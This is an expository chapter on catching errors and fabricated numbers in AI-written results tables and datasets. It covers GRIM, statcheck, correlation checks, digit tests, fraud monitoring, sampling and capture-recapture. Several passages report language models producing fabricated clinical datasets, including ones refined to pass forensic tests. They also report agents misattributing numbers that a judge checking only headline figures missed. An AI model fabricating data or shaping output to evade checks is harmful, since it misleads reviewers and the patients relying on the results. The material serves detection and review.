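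Newer systems use a language model to summarize the transcript of a consultation. A summary leaves out most of the conversation on purpose, so the reviewer can't check it word by word against the recording. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues review, omissions accounted for most of the errors in these summaries. Omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page.

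## Consistency tests and statistical patterns in fabricated data

A **consistency test** checks whether reported numbers follow a rule that correct numbers must obey. For example, if a table lists 240 patients in total but its two groups have 120 and 118, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, even if all of them look reasonable. A computer can use such tests to find some errors without having the correct numbers. The tests don't depend on the reviewer's expectations, as a plausibility check does, or require the source, as a spot-check does.

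Readers of the stem-cell trial report could have left part of their checking to a program that subtracts one column from another, which would have flagged the wrong change in oxygen uptake. Such a program could also raise false alarms in other reports. If some patients miss the second measurement, the average change covers fewer people than the first average, so it may not equal the difference between the two averages.

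### Totals and percentages

In a group of 120 patients, each patient adds 0.83 percentage points. Eighteen patients with headaches make up 15.0% of the group and nineteen make up 15.8%, so a table that gives 15.3% must contain an error. Of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0% to 100.0%, only 121 are possible with 120 patients, so a figure written without regard to the size of the group has about a 12% chance of passing this check.

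This test catches both of the garbled headache rates in the invented drug trial, because 51.0% and 1.5% are impossible with 120 patients. It misses the misattributed 7.5%, a real rate from the placebo group, because the two groups are the same size. If the medicine group had 116 patients, the test would catch this error too, since 8 of 116 is 6.9% and 9 of 116 is 7.8%.

The test has no power in large groups. With 1,000 patients, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, and if the table rounds to whole percentages, 100 patients are enough to make every value possible.

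Adding up a column catches any single changed entry. It misses two errors that cancel out, such as three headaches moved from the women's row to the men's. It also misses a wrong entry if the model calculated the total from it.

### GRIM

The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies the same idea to averages of whole numbers. Suppose 25 people rate a service from 1 to 5, and a report gives their average as 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 25 × 3.47 = 86.75, but whole numbers always add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so the reported average is impossible.

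The possible averages of 25 whole-number ratings are 0.04 apart, so only a quarter of all values with two decimals can occur. If a wrong average is equally likely to end in any two digits, the test catches 75% of wrong averages. If 5% of the averages in a report are wrong and the test flags no correct ones, the share of errors among the averages that pass falls to 1.3%. Reviewers with the EduPanel experts' catch rate and false-alarm rate would only reduce it to about 3.2%.

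With 100 or more ratings, every average with two decimals is possible, so GRIM catches nothing. The same happens when 25 people each answer four questions and the reported average covers all 100 answers. GRIM also doesn't apply to quantities measured in fractions, such as weight, and it can't detect an error that produces another possible value, such as 3.48 in place of 3.44.

A flag means that the average and the group size are inconsistent, but the average may still be correct. If only 19 of the 25 people answered the question and their ratings add up to 66, the average is 3.47, and the report doesn't state that six people didn't answer.

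In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Brown and Heathers tried the method on 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. They could apply it to only 71, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. People wrote these articles before language models were in use, so impossible averages aren't a sign that a machine invented the data.

### Statcheck

A statistical result often includes numbers that can be calculated from one another. In the invented trial, a chi-square test comparing the 18 headaches on the medicine with the 9 on the placebo gives a statistic of 3.38, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.066. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the medicine had no effect on headaches. If the model gives a statistic of 3.38 with a p-value of 0.03, a reader can recalculate the p-value and find the mismatch.

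The program statcheck does this automatically. As Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, it converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that usually depends on the sample size) and compares it with the reported one.

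Statcheck allows for rounding. A t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported p < 0.05. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so the program accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. About half of those articles contained at least one p-value that didn't match its statistic. One in eight contained a mismatch that changed whether the result counted as statistically significant.

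They also compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles. The program read only 67.5% of the 1,148 results found by hand. Most of the results it missed had an extra number in the middle or were in a table. Statcheck may therefore miss a machine-written results table entirely, although a programmer could write a similar test for a table with a known layout.

A later guide, *statcheck*, gives a catch rate of 85.3% to 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% to 4% for the results that the program can read, depending on the settings. The manual check found that 4.3% of p-values were inconsistent. At that frequency, if both rates were at their worst, only about half of the flagged results would be real inconsistencies.

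Many false alarms occur because researchers who run many tests sometimes adjust their p-values upwards, a legitimate practice that leaves the p-value inconsistent with its test statistic. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* cites a critic, Schmidt, who argues that statcheck might discourage such adjustments and that nobody should use it. Nuijten and colleagues had already judged in 2015 that the adjustments were too rare to distort their results, because only 96 of the 30,717 articles mention the best-known one, the Bonferroni correction. But researchers may have used other methods or left the correction unnamed, so that count is an imperfect measure of how often they adjusted their p-values. The objection matters less for reviewers, who can treat a flag as a reason to look at the result and not as proof of an error.

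### Single variables and joint structure

Sometimes a language model produces a whole dataset, with a row for each patient and a column for each variable. Arithmetic tests are of little use on such a table, because most of its entries aren't totals or averages of other entries. Reviewers can look for statistical patterns instead.

A program can fairly easily make a single column look right. If the average age should be 85.6, it can generate any set of ages and shift them all by the same amount to match. The relations between columns, known as the **joint structure**, are much harder to get right. Nine variables have nine averages but 36 pairs, and each pair has its own correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two variables rise and fall together.

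The values in each column of a table don't determine how the columns relate to each other. Shuffling each column of a real table of 1,000 patients separately doesn't change that column's average, spread or histogram, because it still contains the same values. But each patient's age is now next to another patient's length of stay. The correlations between columns drop to about zero, and some surgery dates fall after the discharge dates. A reviewer who looked only at a summary of each variable would notice no difference.

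Statisticians were looking for fabricated data long before language models existed. According to *The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud in clinical trials*, statistical methods for finding fraud all assume that plausible data are hard to invent, particularly when there are many related variables.

### The hip-fracture experiment

In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models handle the relationships between variables. They used the records of 1,000 patients who had surgery for a broken hip in Japan in 2025, with 12 variables including age, days until surgery, length of stay, amount of rehabilitation, and the Barthel Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a patient manages everyday activities.

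In September 2026 the researchers gave three models the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each of the nine numerical variables, and the proportions for the other three. They asked each model to write 1,000 patient records with clinically plausible relations between the variables, but didn't supply any correlations. Each model produced one dataset, which nobody edited.

| Compared with the real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
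|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in means, in standard deviations | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average difference in correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest difference in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |
| Records with too much rehabilitation for the length of stay | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Gemini's dataset matched the averages almost perfectly and broke none of the plausibility rules, which covered impossible scores, negative waiting times, rehabilitation that started after discharge, and more rehabilitation than a patient could have received during the stay. But its correlations were off by 0.105 on average and by up to 0.262. Correlations in two random samples of 1,000 patients from the same hospitals would differ by somewhat less than 0.04 on average, so Gemini's average error was about three times what chance would produce.

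The accuracy of a dataset's averages did not predict the accuracy of its correlations. GPT's dataset had the least accurate averages but the smallest average error in its correlations. A column could also have the right mean and standard deviation and still be wrong. Barthel scores at admission had a mean of 15.9 and a standard deviation of 26.6 in both the real data and Gemini's, but the median was 5 in the real data and 0 in Gemini's.

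The results from Momosaki and colleagues allow a rough comparison, which they did not make themselves, between the models and a dataset with unrelated columns. If every correlation had been zero, the average error for the ten pairs of variables they selected as clinically relevant would have been 0.27. Gemini's average error was 0.11 and GPT's was 0.13, so these two models reproduced a good part of the relationships between the variables. Claude's was 0.27, no better than shuffled columns, because it made some relationships far too weak and others far too strong.

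Claude's largest error was in the correlation between rehabilitation and length of stay. Patients who stay longer usually receive more rehabilitation, and the correlation was 0.73 in the real data but 0.02 in Claude's dataset. That probably explains the 24 records that broke the rehabilitation rule, since some short stays will include a large amount of treatment if the two values are almost independent. A simple rule about single records can therefore reveal a missing correlation, but only if the correlation is so weak that impossible combinations appear.

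An analyst who trusted these data could reach false conclusions. In Claude's dataset, a formula based on the other variables predicted 63% of the variation in patients' Barthel scores at discharge. When Momosaki and colleagues applied the formula to the real patients, it did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. The formula also gave a large weight to the amount of rehabilitation, which had almost no weight in the real data.

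The researchers could measure these errors because they had the real records. A reviewer with only the machine-written dataset would have to judge its correlations by what she expects. She would probably question a correlation of 0.02 between rehabilitation and length of stay. But few clinicians could say whether the correlation between Barthel scores at admission and discharge should be 0.36, as in the real data, or 0.58, as in Gemini's.

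Each model wrote only one dataset, and another attempt might turn out differently, so the results can't rank the models. The study also didn't involve deception. The researchers were exploring whether such datasets could help teams prepare their analyses before they get access to patient records, and they conclude that nobody should use the datasets to estimate effects or treat patients.

### Fabricated eye trials in 2023 and 2025

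In 2023, the ophthalmology researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent the data for a trial of two kinds of corneal transplant. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Giannaccare said they wanted to show that a model could produce convincing results in minutes, even results that contradict the evidence. A real trial with 77 participants had found the two operations about equally good for up to two years.

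At the request of Nature's news team, the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu then examined the dataset with a screening protocol. Many of the invented patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex, and their vision before the operation didn't correlate with their vision afterwards. In the news story, which AIScholar reposted, Wilkinson said that the dataset would look real to an untrained eye.

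Another analysis, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, lists seven flaws found with a short program. They include many patients aged exactly 17, some operations at weekends, and no missing values. But its author didn't object to the lack of correlation between vision before and after surgery, and wouldn't have expected a strong one. So experts can disagree about whether a pattern is suspicious.

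Real datasets can also have no missing values, although this is impossible in real life according to the analysis. The data on the 1,000 real hip-fracture patients were complete because Momosaki and colleagues had excluded incomplete records. A reviewer has to know how the researchers prepared a dataset before treating its completeness as a warning.

In a follow-up study with a larger group, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, the ophthalmologists (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They ran 304 forensic tests on the datasets, and 103 (34%) showed signs of fabrication. Each dataset had at least one of three flaws: visits at weekends, names that didn't match the patients' sex, or very weak correlations. The tests also revealed wrongly calculated ages and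 repeated patterns in the last digits.

The team then instructed a customised version of the model to avoid known flaws and had it produce 12 more datasets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests (5%) found a problem, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

By a rough calculation, the refined datasets looked about as authentic as real data. If each of 25 tests flagged 5% of genuine datasets by chance, a genuine dataset would get about 1.3 flags on average, and 28% of genuine datasets would get none. The refined datasets averaged 1.2 flags, and a third of them passed. The 5% rate is too high for some tests, though, because a check of names against recorded sex should hardly ever flag a genuine dataset. Several refined datasets also still had suspiciously shaped distributions.

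The result may not extend to larger trials. Igiogbe (2026), in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, points out that the datasets were deliberately simple and that people helped the model distribute the variables. A real trial may record dozens of variables at many hospitals, so the model would have to reproduce far more relationships between variables correctly. However, Igiogbe suggests that a model working on its own could run the standard tests on its output and correct any problems they find.

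Most people who use a language model for data work don't ask it to evade detection. If a model can't open a file and fills in invented records, those records may have the usual flaws that simple tests would catch. The 34% figure is closer to that situation than the 5% figure, although the first datasets came from a 2024 model and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

### Detectors trained on fabricated tables

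Reviewers more often receive a table of results than a dataset, and invented results tables have their own patterns. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology with made-up experiments, and compared their tables with those in 1,012 recent papers by people. The invented numbers were more regular than the real ones. They repeated the same values more often, rose or fell more steadily down a column, and had fewer decimals. They also had less arithmetic coherence, meaning that the differences and percentage changes between neighbouring values fitted together less often.

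People had trouble noticing this. Three doctoral students in computer science looked at 25 invented and 25 real tables without surrounding text. Their judgements scored 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With only three participants, the score is a rough estimate.

Huang and colleagues then trained a program to recognise the patterns. It caught 93% of new papers by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 5% of human-written papers. When they tested it on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, it caught only 22%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 17 to 4.

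The program may also have relied less on the numbers than its name suggests. A version that used only the shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, did almost as well as the full version on GPT-4o's papers. GPT-4o apparently laid out its tables in distinctive ways, whatever numbers they contained. A detector that learns such patterns would stop working once a model lays out its tables differently. The program also can't detect one false table in an otherwise genuine paper, because it takes the median over all the paper's tables.

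### Digit tests

Some tests ignore the meaning of the numbers and only count their digits. The best known uses Benford's law, which says that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with probability

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5% start with 9. Growth helps explain why. A company whose sales rise by 7% a year needs about ten years to get from 100 to 200 but only about a year and a half to get from 900 to 1,000. Its sales therefore start with a 1 for much longer than with a 9. An auditor might become suspicious if a large firm's invoice amounts started with every digit equally often.

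Benford's law only works for numbers that range widely, usually over several powers of ten. Half of the real hip-fracture patients were between 81 and 91 years old, so most of their ages start with 8 or 9, and only ages of 100 or more start with 1. Adult heights in centimetres fail the test too, because almost all of them start with 1. Applying the law to such data would make honest researchers' work look fabricated.

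Numbers from language models may also pass the test without anyone trying to make them pass. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow the law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of the expected 10%. When its answers were wrong, the distribution of the first incorrect digit was close to Benford's law. The experiment tested arithmetic rather than invented data, so it doesn't show that fabricated invoices would pass, but it gives a reason to expect little from the test.

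If a scale measures weight to a tenth of a kilogram, the last digit is almost random, so each digit should appear about 10% of the time. Suppose 40 of 200 weights end in 7, where about 20 would be normal. If the other digits are evenly spread, fewer than 1% of honest datasets would have last digits this uneven.

This test also fails for many ordinary variables. Barthel scores go up in steps of five, so they always end in 0 or 5. Nurses may round blood pressure to the nearest ten, and shops often set prices that end in 9. A short table has too few numbers for the test, since 20 values give an average of only two for each digit. And if a model uses a program to generate random measurements, the last digits will be as evenly spread as in real data.

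Neither kind of digit test can find an isolated error. If one weight in a genuine dataset of 200 is wrong, the share of each digit changes by half a percentage point at most.

### The fraudulent centre in a stroke trial

When a trial runs in many hospitals, each hospital's data can be compared with the others'. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, list patterns a coordinating office can look for: rounded values, preferred digits, weekend visits, strange correlations, and measurements too far from the average or too close to it.

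The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) can be used to test checks for fabricated data because the source of its fabrication is known. Between 1989 and 1995 it enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres. Centre 2013, in the Netherlands, reported 438 patients. According to Igiogbe, a court confirmed that at least 349 of them had never taken part. The neurologist in charge had used the identities of real stroke patients from his clinic.

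de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed the trial with software that ran 838 tests on each centre. The analysts knew that there had been fraud, but not where or of what kind. The software compared each centre with all the others and combined the results into a single p-value. It flagged five centres with a p-value below 0.05.

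The fraudulent centre came second, with a p-value of about 1 in 14,000. It had reported only serious side effects. Its blood pressures and laboratory results also varied too little, both between patients and from one visit to the next. A plausibility check would have worked badly here, because data that vary too little contain fewer extreme values for a reviewer to find. The low variation was visible only in comparison with the spread at other hospitals.

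The most unusual centre, with a p-value of 1 in 100,000, had not fabricated any data. Its 113 patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere, with more bleeding and more abnormal test results. The score measures how different a centre is, and a centre can differ for legitimate reasons.

The other three flagged centres had p-values of about 0.03, and de Viron and colleagues recommend looking more closely at them in a running trial. Chance could explain these flags, since a threshold of 0.05 flags about three of 59 ordinary centres. Overall, the software caught the only known fraud and flagged four of the other 59 centres, a false-alarm rate of about 7%. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the software catches fraud.

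False alarms cost little here, because sending someone to five hospitals is much cheaper than inspecting 60. An early visit might have been worthwhile, since the software would have flagged the centre in May 1991, after a quarter of its data had come in, and the trial's own team became suspicious in June 1992. But this was a retrospective analysis of cleaned data, and several of its authors work for CluePoints, which offers this kind of monitoring.

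The statistics did not prove the fraud, but in 1993 a laboratory found that the centre's blood samples were all mixtures from a few people. Because that evidence came from outside the dataset, more realistic invented measurements could not have changed it.

The method depends on most of the data being genuine. De Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss problems that affect more than 20% of the data. If a language model had written the records for all 60 centres, every centre might have had too little variation, and none would have stood out.

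### Coherent but false numbers

Arithmetic tests work best against garbled numbers, and against fabricated ones that the model generated without regard to the other numbers in the table. When the group size is correct and the figures are unadjusted, these tests raise almost no false alarms. Human reviewers can become less careful after checking many numbers or when errors are rare, but a program applies the same rule to every number. There is little reason not to run the tests on every table, whether a person or an AI system starts the program.

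Other errors leave the numbers consistent with each other. Suppose the language model swaps the labels of the two groups in the invented drug trial, so that the medicine now has 9 headaches and the placebo 18. The percentages still match the counts, and the counts match the totals. The chi-square statistic is still 3.38 and the p-value still 0.066, because the calculation doesn't depend on which group is which. The table passes every test, but the medicine now seems to halve the number of headaches when it actually doubled them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, notes that consistency checks test only whether the reported numbers agree with each other.

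Running code can make such errors harder to find. If a model's program accidentally leaves out 12 of the 120 patients on the medicine, it will calculate every percentage, average and p-value correctly for the remaining 108. A model that wrote the same table by predicting text would probably have produced inconsistent numbers. As models do more of their arithmetic with code, consistency tests may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. They would also have missed the quartiles that differed from Stata's, because those were correct under another definition.

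A single invented figure, such as the dizziness rate in the drug trial, can pass just as easily. A reviewer has to open the trial's records to find out that nobody recorded dizziness.

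## How many numbers to check, and which

A computer can run consistency tests on every number in a table, but a person may need several minutes to look up one number in its source. A reviewer with 200 numbers and one afternoon has to decide how many to look up and which ones. If she picks them at random, she can estimate how many of the 200 are wrong and calculate how uncertain that estimate is.

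### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share *p* of the numbers is wrong. A number drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* numbers drawn independently are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the reviewer recognises every error she draws, her chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 4% of the numbers are wrong, checking 25 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 74 gives a 95% chance.

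Reviewers also miss errors in the numbers they check. The American rules for auditors, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, warn that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. If the reviewer recognises only a share *s* of the errors she draws, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

A reviewer with a catch rate of 44%, like that of the EduPanel experts, has only a 36% chance of finding an error in 25 checks. The table gives the number of checks needed to raise that chance to 95%.

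| Share of numbers that are wrong | Checks needed if she catches every error | Checks needed if she catches 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 67 |
| 4% | 74 | 169 |
| 1% | 299 | 680 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 3,403 |

The formulas assume a large table. In a table of 200 numbers with eight errors, 62 perfect checks are enough, rather than the 74 the formulas give, because the checker never draws the same number twice. Beyond a few thousand numbers, the size of the table has almost no effect on how many checks are needed. A rule such as "check 10%" therefore works badly. It gives less than a 60% chance of finding an error in that table of 200, but near certainty in a table of 2,000 with the same error rate.

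When one number in 500 is wrong, the reviewer would need to check more numbers than most tables contain. An organisation could still combine the samples from many tables that the same model wrote for the same kind of task. It would then learn how reliable the model is, but not whether the table under review is correct.

Finding one error also takes far fewer checks than finding them all. In the table of 200 numbers, 62 checks find two or three of the eight errors on average. For a 95% chance of finding all eight, she would have to check 199 numbers. A spot-check can help her decide whether to trust a table, but it leaves most of the errors in place.

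### When the sample contains no errors

If *n* perfect checks find nothing wrong, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the **rule of three**. The bound is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* numbers would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

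Sixty checks that find no errors therefore put the error rate below 5%, while 25 put it only below 12%. If the table has 200 numbers and she finds no errors in 60, eight of the other 140 could still be wrong. If she catches only 44% of the errors in the numbers she checks, her 60 checks are equivalent to about 26 perfect ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 11%.

### Choosing the numbers

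The obvious numbers to look up are the ones that look odd. A reviewer with the EduPanel experts' catch and false-alarm rates would pick out about 23 numbers from the table with eight errors, and three or four of them would be wrong. A random draw of 23 would contain about one error. Looking up odd numbers therefore finds more errors than checking at random, but only errors that look odd.

But she never looks up the other four or five errors, because they look right. She chooses the numbers by a plausibility check, so looking them up in the source only rules out false alarms.

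Her results are also a poor guide to the numbers she didn't choose. About 15% of the numbers she looked up were wrong. At that rate, the whole table would have 31 errors instead of eight. Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, likewise tells accountants that picking large or unusual items, as they often do, isn't audit sampling and that they can't project the results to the whole population.

Headline numbers deserve a check because errors in them do the most harm. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item where they can't justify the risk of missing an error, and to sample from the rest. But correct headline numbers may be a poor guide to the others. In *Beyond fabrication*, an AI judge checked each paper by an AI research agent against only two or three criteria about where its numbers came from. The agent opus-5.5 failed 14% of these criteria, not many more than the 8% that another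 agent, sol-5.6, failed. Yet a program that searched the agents' files for the source of every number confirmed only 14% of opus-5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of sol-5.6's. The program misses most numbers that have a source, so the unconfirmed ones weren't necessarily wrong. The paper's hypothesis is that the judge looked mainly at headline numbers, which opus-5.5 reported correctly.

A random draw gives every number a chance of being checked. The reviewer should number the cells and use a spreadsheet to choose among them at random, since her own picks may favour certain rows. Checking cells won't show her what the table leaves out. To find omissions, she has to start from the source, for example by picking side effects from the trial's records and looking for them in the table.

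She can often do better by dividing the numbers into groups, or **strata**, according to where they came from. Suppose 180 of the 200 numbers come from the trial report and 20 from web searches, and six of the eight errors are among those 20. A random draw of 25 from all 200 has a 66% chance of including an error. If she instead draws ten of the web numbers and 15 of the others at random, the chance is over 99%. If all eight errors are in the trial report's numbers, the same draw has only a 51% chance of including one.

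To estimate the error rate of the whole table, she has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the table. If three of the ten web numbers she checked are wrong and none of the other 15 are, the estimate is 30% of a tenth, or 3%. Without weighting, she would get 3 out of 25, or 12%.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and tested two ways of sampling from the groups. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of a large set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and they simulated audits that estimated this figure by checking 200 answers. The estimate was typically off by 2.46 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and by 4.56 points when they drew equally from every group. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling therefore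 helped slightly, while equal sampling did much more harm because it used many of the checks on small groups.

Most of the models were overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the answers to check were still chosen at random within each group. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reached a similar result with several AI judges helping to guide human checks. The estimates rested on randomised human audits, so they stayed valid even when the judges shared most of their errors, though bad judges do make such a method less efficient.

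Auditors also weight their samples by money. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British version of the international sampling standard, describes how they can treat each pound as a separate unit, draw pounds at random, and examine the invoice each one belongs to. An invoice for £50,000 is then 100 times as likely to be drawn as one for £500. This method suits a search for overstated amounts. It is less suited to finding understated ones, because a £50,000 invoice entered as £500 is less likely to be drawn than if it had been entered correctly.

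A results table has no such common unit, because a headache rate and an average age can't meaningfully be added together. The reviewer could instead give more weight to numbers that would change the decision if they were wrong. Setting the weights takes judgement, but she can still use them to draw numbers at random.

### Several numbers from one source

Opening a source often takes longer than reading a number in it, so a reviewer may save time by checking several numbers while she has it open. But if the model misread the source, several of those numbers are probably wrong, and if it read the source correctly, they are probably all correct, so she learns less from checking the second number than from checking the first.

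The formula that reduced 15 correlated experts to about two applies here as well. If she checks *m* numbers from each source, and *r* is the correlation between errors from the same source, then *n* checks are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Suppose she checks 60 numbers, four from each of 15 sources, and the correlation is one third. Her 60 checks are worth 30, and if they are all clean, the limit on the error rate is 10% instead of 5%. Checking one number from each of 60 sources would avoid the loss but take longer.

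The same problem arises when an organisation judges a model by a few of its reports. Checking a thousand numbers in three reports tells you little about a fourth if one report can be much worse than another. *Beyond fabrication* allows for this by calculating the uncertainty of its main estimates with whole papers, rather than single numbers, as the units.

### Reading across or entering again

People usually check a number by comparing the table with its source by eye. Experiments on data entry suggest that they do this badly. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) had 195 undergraduates enter 30 data sheets by one of three methods. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and compared it by eye with the paper sheets, and a third used **double entry**, in which people enter the data twice and a computer points out the differences.

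The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who made no check. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items go together.

These students were checking their own typing, and a reviewer might be more alert to a machine's mistakes. In a later experiment, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), 412 undergraduates searched for errors that the researchers had planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry again did substantially better than checking by eye or reading the data aloud, though it was slower than reading aloud alone.

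A reviewer can adapt double entry to a machine-written table. She sees only each number's label, such as "headache, medicine group", finds the value in the source and types it in. A program then compares her value with the one in the table. The table's number can't anchor her because she hasn't seen it, and if she mistypes a value, the mismatch just prompts her to check it again. An error gets through only if she makes the same error as the model, for example because a confusing layout leads both to the wrong row.

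Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person. When students using double entry in the 2019 experiment left errors, they had always made the two entries agree, sometimes by adding a new error. A reviewer might similarly assume that she misread the source and change her entry to match the table. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a version of double entry in which two people enter the data and a third resolves the differences.

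### The yield of checking everything

Drug companies have long checked numbers against their sources. In **source data verification**, a monitor visits the hospitals in a trial and compares the reported data, often most of it, with the patients' records. On-site visits made mainly for this purpose can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, examined how much source data verification changed the data in 1,168 trials by 53 companies and other sponsors. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. All methods together corrected 3.7%, with about a third of the corrections coming from verification. Sheetz and colleagues conclude that verification has a negligible effect on data quality and that monitors should concentrate on the most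 important data.

The low yield doesn't by itself prove this, because nobody knows how many errors remained. Monitors may have corrected little because there were few errors, or because they missed most of them. The researchers cite a cancer trial in which verifying all the data missed four ineligible patients. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024) likewise calls verification a fallible manual process, and warns against concluding that data are correct because someone has verified them. The 2014 researchers also had an interest in the answer, because they worked for drug companies, which pay for the visits, and for Medidata, which supplied the data for the analysis.

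Visits may do more to reveal missing information. In the median trial, hospitals recorded 7.5% of side effects and other adverse events within a day after a visit, and 11.8% within a week. Some of these reports would have arrived anyway. But a monitor who reads the patient's file can notice an unreported migraine that someone checking only the reported numbers would miss.

Many copying errors are also harmless. In four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced the number of errors but had a limited impact on the estimates of how well the drug worked. One wrong egg count among hundreds hardly changes an average. A results table contains the averages themselves, so an error there directly changes a figure that readers see. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into checking the few numbers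 that people will use than the many that went into them.

### Estimating what a check misses

A reviewer who finds six errors doesn't know whether six or 60 remain. She can estimate the number by having a colleague plant errors in a copy of the table before she checks it. If the colleague changes 20 numbers and the reviewer catches 12 of them, along with six real errors, her catch rate is about 60%. The table therefore probably had 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, of which she missed four.

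The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about 7 and 17. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. If the colleague plants decimal slips and the model mostly confuses rows, the reviewer will seem much better than she is. The colleague also needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that nobody publishes the altered copy.

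Planted errors can also help to interpret flags that nobody has looked up. If a check has catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, and it flags a share *q* of the numbers, the share that is wrong is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

When a check flags 44% of wrong numbers and 10% of correct ones, 23 flags in a table of 200 numbers give an estimated error rate of 4.4%. With 20 flags the estimate would be zero, and with 26 it would be 8.8%. A difference of three flags can easily arise by chance, so a check this weak can't measure the error rate of a single table.

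Choi and colleagues found the same difficulty when they used one language model to judge another's answers and corrected for the judge's mistakes in an equivalent way. Of 56 pairs of models, only six reduced the number of human checks needed on the multiple-choice questions above, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but accepting every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Using Claude as the judge would have required four times as many human checks as an ordinary random sample.

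The other way to estimate missed errors is to have two reviewers check the same table separately and compare their findings. Biologists use this method, **capture–recapture**, to count animals: they mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying it to proofreaders in 1975. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total number of errors is about

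*ab* / *c*.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, a second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer caught six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If her 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. Together the two found 16, so about four remain. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number remaining as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / *c*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of errors each reviewer found and *c* is the number both found. Here that is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4.

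The method assumes that each reviewer is as likely to find an error the other missed as one the other found, which is rarely true. According to *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from the book-proofreading project Distributed Proofreaders, the formula underestimates how many errors remain when some are harder to find than others.

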